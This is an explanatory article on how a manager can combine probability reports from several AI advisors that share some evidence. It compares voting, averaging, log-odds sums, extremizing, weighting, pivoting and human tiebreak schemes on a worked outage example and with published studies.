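Debate is the only one of these protocols that researchers have tried with human judges, and the two experiments described here did not divide the facts among the debaters. The other protocols were tested with AI agents making the decision, so their accuracy may differ when a person decides. A person reads more slowly and may already favor one option, but may also know things about the company that no system has read.

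The missing tests could use the setup from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), which measures how well one person leads three AI agents through hidden-profile problems in which half of the clues are public and half are private. Researchers could assign each leader one of the protocols in the table and compare the leaders' decisions with those of people who have every clue.

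## Rules for combining the advisors' answers

Advisors often send only a recommendation or a probability, so the manager needs a rule for combining their answers. Some rules use only those answers, while others also need the advisors' past accuracy, an estimate of how informative their shared evidence is, or their predictions of one another's answers.

### Majority vote

A majority vote picks the option that most advisors recommend. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the advisors are equally accurate and their answers are independent given the truth, no rule based on the same votes is more accurate than a majority vote. The manager's four systems vote 4 to 0 for rolling back the release (option A), although the seven facts together favor taking out the storage unit (option B).

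Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions whose answers nobody could check automatically. They asked five openly available models each yes-or-no question 25 times per model and pooled the 125 answers. On one set of factual questions, taking the majority of one model's answers raised accuracy from 74% for a single answer to 80%. But neither a majority vote nor any of four more elaborate rules consistently beat a single answer across the four sets of questions. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every rule did about as well as guessing.

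In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and one solution was selected by the consensus of several different models. The paper reports that this was 0.5 to 20 points more accurate on seven benchmarks than taking the first model's most frequent answer. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors. A reasoning problem can have many wrong answers, so models that err independently rarely give the same one. The manager has only two options, however, so any two advisors that are wrong will agree with each other.

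### Averages

A vote ignores how confident each advisor is, while an average uses this information. The manager can average the probabilities:

average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

She can also average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. The two methods differ most when one advisor is nearly certain. Averaging 99% and 50% gives 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives 91%.

Averaging works best when some estimates are too high and others too low, which Tindale and Winget call *bracketing* the truth (*Learning While Deciding in Groups*, 2017). Suppose two people estimate a quantity at 60 and 90. If the truth is 70, their errors are 10 and 20, but their average is off by only 5. If the truth is 50, both are too high, and their average is off by 25, the same as the average of their errors. All four of the manager's systems report 88% for A when the full evidence gives 27%,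 so their errors don't cancel and the average is also 88%.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested averages of 15 models' forecasts on 94 prediction-market questions, all resolved after the models were trained. It measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The average probability scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the average log-odds did worse than either. All three did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The models had no internet access, so they may have had little relevant information to combine.

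### Adding log-odds

If the advisors have entirely separate evidence, an average is too cautious, because each new piece of evidence should move the total further. The right rule is then to add their log-odds:

total = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Adding the advisors' log-odds assumes that the options start out equally likely, that each advisor weighs its evidence correctly, and that the advisors' evidence is independent given the truth. If some options start out more likely than others, each advisor's figure already includes the starting log-odds, so the manager has to subtract all but one copy of them from the sum.

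The manager's systems break the independence assumption because they share the ticket, so their sum of +8 greatly overstates the case for A.

### Extremizing

*Extremizing* is a compromise between averaging and adding. It pushes the average away from even odds by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor a:

total = a × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

A factor of 1 gives the average and a factor of n gives the sum. The right factor depends on how much evidence the advisors share.

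*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads. Each expert should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds, so their average is also two thirds, but someone who had seen both flips would say three quarters. Adding the experts' log-odds gives 80%, which is too high because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias. The correct answer here comes from multiplying the average log-odds by about 1.6, whereas averaging uses a factor of 1 and adding uses a factor of 2.

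*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that extremizing, which moves the average forecast further from even odds, has improved forecasts in practice, and that more of it is needed when the experts' information overlaps less. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that forecasts from teams of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, often need very little extremizing or none. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that when experts share a lot of information, the best rule can even move their average toward even odds.

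In the outage example, multiplying the average of +2 by a factor of 2 gives +4, or 98% for A. A factor below 1 would make the manager less confident, but she would still choose A because no positive factor can change the sign.

The rule goes wrong by pushing the average away from even odds. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* describes extremizing as a push away from the experts' common starting point, which is even odds only if they start with no information. The manager's systems all start with the ticket, which puts them at +3. Their average is +2, so pushing it away from +3 moves it toward B.

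### Weights from past accuracy

An advisor with a better record should count for more. Ai and colleagues prove that, when votes are independent given the truth, the best weight for an advisor that is right with probability x on a two-option question is

weight = log [ x / (1 − x) ]

With K options, an advisor that is right a fraction x of the time gets a weight of ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]. With two options, advisors that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The 90% advisor outweighs the 60% and 80% advisors together, but the 70% and 80% advisors together narrowly outweigh it.

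Positive weights can't overturn a unanimous vote, so the manager would still choose A. Weights could matter if the hardware system found that the storage unit was failing and cast the only vote for B. If the other three systems were each right 70% of the time, the hardware system would outweigh them only if it were right more than about 93% of the time.

Advisors' track records are also hard to measure. If an advisor is right 75% of the time, its score over 20 past outages has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Tindale and Winget warn that weighting supposed experts more heavily can backfire, since some owe their past success to luck and will do worse next time.

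In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had far more data. They compared 70 AI forecasters from a public benchmark in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 resolved questions. In each group, they set aside the best forecaster and combined pairs of the others, using half the questions to set the weights and the other half to test them.

| Rule for combining two weaker forecasters | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best forecaster | Pairs that matched or beat both of their own members |
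|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 6% | 66% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28% | 96% |
| Average of log-odds | 5% | 61% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 7% | 91% |

Learned weights clearly helped, but related questions could fall in both halves, so the weights may help less on new topics. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so some of the gain may have come from correcting forecasts that were too high or too low overall. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights on probabilities matched or beat the best forecaster. But Peng and colleagues identified these pairs from the test results, and a user would have to choose a pair beforehand. With three forecasters instead of two, the count rose to 12 groups, and with four or five it was 11 again.

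Douven also tried weights learned from 160 older questions. They lowered the Brier score to 0.241, from 0.313 for the average, but that is only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined estimate. The size of a model's weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy. It had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent the model's errors were, though with only 15 models this could be due to chance.

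A search for simpler formulas found one that subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability. It scored 0.243, which Douven takes as evidence that a few complementary error patterns account for most of the benefit. But the formula only produces probabilities between 27% and 73%, so it may have beaten the average largely by avoiding confident mistakes.

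Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the advisors agree with one another, without knowing any correct answers. With four models, including GPT-4o, answers combined using the estimated weights were right on 73.7% of questions about which of two responses people preferred, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote. On a test of general knowledge, the weighted answers scored 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for the majority vote and 91.0% for the best single model. Because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, two advisors that make the same mistakes could both get too much weight. The method still beat majority voting with eight models, some from the same family.

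### Subtracting the shared evidence

None of these rules separates what the advisors have in common from what each has found. Let S be the log-odds that the shared material supports on its own, including any starting log-odds, and let Uᵢ be the weight of advisor i's unique facts. Each advisor reports

Lᵢ = S + Uᵢ

The full evidence contains S once and every Uᵢ once. The sum of the reports contains S n times, so the manager has to subtract n − 1 copies:

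total = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − (n − 1) × S

In the outage example, this gives 8 − 3 × 3 = −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance that A is right, so the manager chooses B. All seven facts together support the same probability, though the manager hasn't seen any of the unique facts.

The correction doesn't favor B in general. If two of the systems had found facts for A instead, the reports would be +4, +4, +2 and +2. The corrected total would be 12 − 9 = +3, and she would choose A.

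The same formula can take the form of extremizing:

total = S + n × (average of the Lᵢ − S)

The average is one unit below the ticket's +3, and multiplying this difference by four gives 3 − 4 = −1.

The manager can estimate S by giving one extra advisor only the incident ticket. It should report +3, or about 95% for A. All four specialized advisors are less confident in A than that, so she can tell without any arithmetic that each must have found something against A.

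### Overlap and noise

The correction assumes that every fact is known either to all the advisors or to only one. Suppose the ticket didn't mention the spring outage, but three of the four systems knew about it from their own records. The extra advisor would then report +2. Those three systems would each still report +2, and the fourth would report +1. The corrected total would be 7 − 3 × 2 = +1, which favors A, even though the seven facts have not changed. The sum counts the spring outage three times, and the correction removes none of those copies.

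Giving the extra advisor material that some of the systems lack causes the opposite error. If its material also included the spring outage, the extra advisor would report +3 and the total would be 7 − 9 = −2, which leaves the outage out completely. If only two systems had information about the outage, the formula would count it as evidence against A.

In principle, the manager could correct for every partial overlap by getting a separate reading of the material that each combination of advisors shares, but four advisors have 11 such combinations. It would be easier to ask for the facts and count each one once. That would also be the only option when facts matter only together, as with the supply truck and the fire in the evacuation task, because then the log-odds can't simply be added.

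Small errors in the reports are a more common danger, because the formula triples any error in S. The manager chooses B only if the estimate of S is above 8/3, which corresponds to 93.5% for A. If the extra advisor reported 92% instead of 95%, she would choose A. Rounding alone could leave her without a clear answer. If every system rounded to the nearest 5%, she would receive four reports of 90% and one of 95%, and the corrected total would be almost zero.

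Suppose each of the five reports has an independent random error with a standard deviation of s on the log-odds scale. The corrected total then has a standard deviation of

s × √(n + (n − 1)²)

which is 3.6s for four advisors. With s equal to 0.5, a system that should report 88% will usually report between 82% and 92%. That seems fairly precise, but the manager would still choose A 29% of the time. Averaging four separate readings of the ticket would lower this to 21%.

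Errors that all the advisors share do less harm. If a leading question adds 0.5 to every report, including the extra advisor's, the total rises by 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The plain sum would count the shared error four times, but the correction counts it once. The correction does not reduce a misreading that only one system makes, which is a reason to run the extra advisor on the same model as the others and ask it the same question.

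### Predictions of the other advisors

If the manager doesn't know exactly what the advisors have in common, she can't prepare an extra advisor. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll propose asking each person for their own estimate and their prediction of the others' average estimate. The gap between the two shows how far private information has moved that person's estimate.

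An advisor that has read the ticket and found the storage unit running hot puts its own log-odds at +2. It knows the other advisors have the ticket, but not what else they have found. If it expects their other findings to be neutral on average, it predicts that their log-odds will average +3. Using this prediction as the estimate of S in the correction gives −1 again.

A more careful advisor would expect the other systems' unseen facts to lean toward A, because it rates A as 88% likely. If each unseen fact could add or subtract 1, the expected lean is 0.35 and the prediction is +3.35. The corrected total is then 8 − 3 × 3.35 = −2.1, which exaggerates the case for B but leads to the right choice. An advisor that assumes the others will answer as it did would predict +2, and the manager would choose A again.

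Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that language models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at predicting which answer was true. But those models all had the same questions and no private documents, so the result doesn't show how well an advisor can guess what others conclude from material it hasn't read.

Palley and Soll call their method *pivoting*. With f as the average of people's own estimates and g as the average of their predictions of others, the rule is

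estimate = f + k × (f − g)

The correction above has this form too, with k equal to n − 1. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) gives the best k for a large crowd estimating a quantity. It is 1/(pw), where p is the proportion of people who have private information and w is the weight each of them gives it. The person combining the answers rarely knows p or w, and guessing them too low makes k too large. Palley and Soll therefore suggest the *minimal pivot*, with k equal to 1, which is the smallest correction the model allows. Rilling proposes the *neutral pivot*, with k equal to 2. For a large crowd that fits the model, this is the largest k that never gives a higher expected squared error than the simple average.

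Rilling compared these rules on 12 sets of human estimates, with 46 to 165 people answering each question. The neutral pivot was more accurate than the simple average on all 12 sets, and on eight of them it was the most accurate of seven rules. When people estimated the calories in pictured food, the typical error was 419 calories with the simple average, 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with the neutral pivot. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the improvements from other recent methods of this kind as mild.

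For the outage, on the log-odds scale, the minimal pivot gives 2 − 1 = +1 and the neutral pivot gives 2 − 2 = 0. Both move toward the right answer but don't reach it, because they are designed to avoid overcorrecting. The correction is smaller with probabilities, where even a k of 3 gives 88% − 3 × 7%, or about 67% for A, because large differences in evidence appear as small differences in probability near 100%. When Palley and Soll had people estimate the bias of coins, minimal pivoting also worked less well for coins that nearly always or almost never came up heads.

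### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy criticize voting as "biased for shallow, lowest common denominator information" at the expense of specialized knowledge. Under the rule they propose, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule then picks the option that gets more votes than people predicted.

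Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through the standard example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% will say the same. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 92% yes, but only 80% say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

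The rule works only if a minority of systems answers correctly and predicts that the majority will answer incorrectly. The manager's panel has no such minority, because no single system has enough evidence to choose B. Option A gets 100% of the votes, and no prediction can be higher than that, so the rule either picks A or, if every system predicted a unanimous vote, ends in a tie.

The rule would help if the hardware system had found a failing unit and voted for B. The other systems would predict that everyone would follow the ticket, so their predicted share for A would be well above the actual 75%, and the rule would pick B. But the rule would also pick B if the hardware system had misread its sensors, because in this situation it favors any unexpected dissent, whether or not the dissenter has good evidence.

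Tests with AI advisors have mostly gone against the surprisingly popular rule. In Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four language models judged 871 code reviews, and it and related rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Their confidence was better calibrated, with errors 21% to 32% lower. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on 35 very hard questions, but no better than chance on other sets. Most models got most of those hard questions wrong, so reversing their majority vote would also have scored well.

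Ai and colleagues explain this with a model in which advisors are independent and at least as good as chance, so a majority tends to be right and a rule that corrects the majority has little to fix. They calculate the expected votes from the advisors' past answers instead of asking the advisors to predict them. In a simulation with four advisors that were right 60% to 90% of the time on two-option questions, this version of the rule scored 80% and a majority vote 85%. Their own "inverse" rule, which compares the votes with what one would expect if each advisor had given a different answer, scored 90%. It also beat majority voting on real data, by about half a point to one point. But it can't overturn a unanimous vote either, so it also picks A for the outage.

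| Rule | What the manager needs besides the answers | Result for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | 4 to 0 | A |
| Average log-odds | Nothing | +2 | A |
| Sum of log-odds | Nothing | +8 | A |
| Extremized average | A factor, here 2 | +4 | A |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | Each advisor's past results | Unanimous | A |
| Surprisingly popular | Predictions of the vote | At least as popular as predicted | A or a tie |
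| Minimal pivot | Predictions of the others' average | +1 | A |
| Neutral pivot | Predictions of the others' average | 0 | Neither |
| Sum minus shared evidence | A reading of the common material | −1 | B |

### Independent judgments and a tiebreaker

The manager could use a formula or weigh the answers herself. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees an AI's advice and then decides, with a *hybrid confirmation tree*. In the tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

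Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI help, rather than running it with new participants.

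The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The difference came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right after seeing AI advice | Right with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

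People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The tiebreaker added about 7.8 points in the first row (21% × 37) and lost about 4.3 in the second (13% × 33), for a net gain of 3.5 points, close to the overall estimate.

If the two people and the AI made independent errors, the tree's accuracy would be

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

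where h is the accuracy of each person and a is the AI's. The three terms cover cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. With people at 70% and an AI at 77%, the tree would be right 81% of the time. If the same people saw the AI's advice and responded to it at the rates in the table, they would be right 75% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

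The tree still had an advantage when the AI also explained its advice. It did better in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three losses came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI 87%, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance. People would have done better there by following the AI more often.

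The tree also takes more work, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the average disagreement rate of about 33%, each additional correct decision took roughly seven tiebreaks. Part of the benefit may come from having another person, since the comparison is between two people with an AI and one person with an AI. The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote among the three. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the tiebreaks, since tiebreaks are a minority of cases. When the tiebreaker was one of the best performers, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest performers and 5.6 points for the strongest.

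For the outage, the tree fails in the same way as a vote. The manager reads the ticket and favors the rollback, and the AI panel also recommends it. Because they agree, nobody consults a second person. Their judgments are independent in that neither side saw the other's answer, but both rely on the ticket.

### The decision-maker's own judgment

The manager can still use one step from the tree and write down her own probability before she reads the reports. If she has read only the ticket, her answer gives her another estimate of S with little extra effort. It also guards against counting the ticket again, because the correction treats her as a fifth advisor with no unique facts. The sum becomes 8 + 3 = 11, she subtracts four copies of S instead of three, and the total is still 11 − 12 = −1. If she reads the reports first, she can no longer tell what she would have believed from the ticket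 alone.

Writing down an answer could also make her reluctant to change it. When correct advice contradicted their own answer, people in Berger and colleagues' datasets adopted it only about a third of the time. Her written answer is therefore more useful as a number to put into the formula than as a position to defend.

There is a reasonable case for letting her combine the answers without a formula. She may know something that none of the systems was given, such as that a technician has just repaired the storage unit's cooling. She can read the advisors' reasons and notice a mistake, and people who saw the advice rejected wrong answers far more often than independent tiebreakers did. Others will also hold her responsible. The only rule that finds the right answer depends on an estimate of S, which is itself a judgment, and the rule triples any error in that estimate.

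But people have a poor record of using their own discretion in this task. Berger and colleagues conclude that people can't distinguish right from wrong advice well enough and that they use too little advice overall. In the outage example, the manager would have to notice that the four advisors recommend A with 88% confidence when the ticket alone warrants 95%. Few people would see that gap as a reason to choose B.

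She can keep using the formula by entering her private knowledge as one more fact with a weight. If the repair makes the rollback more likely to be the right choice and she gives that fact a weight of +2, the total changes from −1 to +1 and she chooses A. Someone else can then check both the fact and the weight, which would be much harder if she had overruled the panel. When the margin is so small that a rounding error in one report could reverse the result, she has good reason to ask the systems what they found before she relies on the total.
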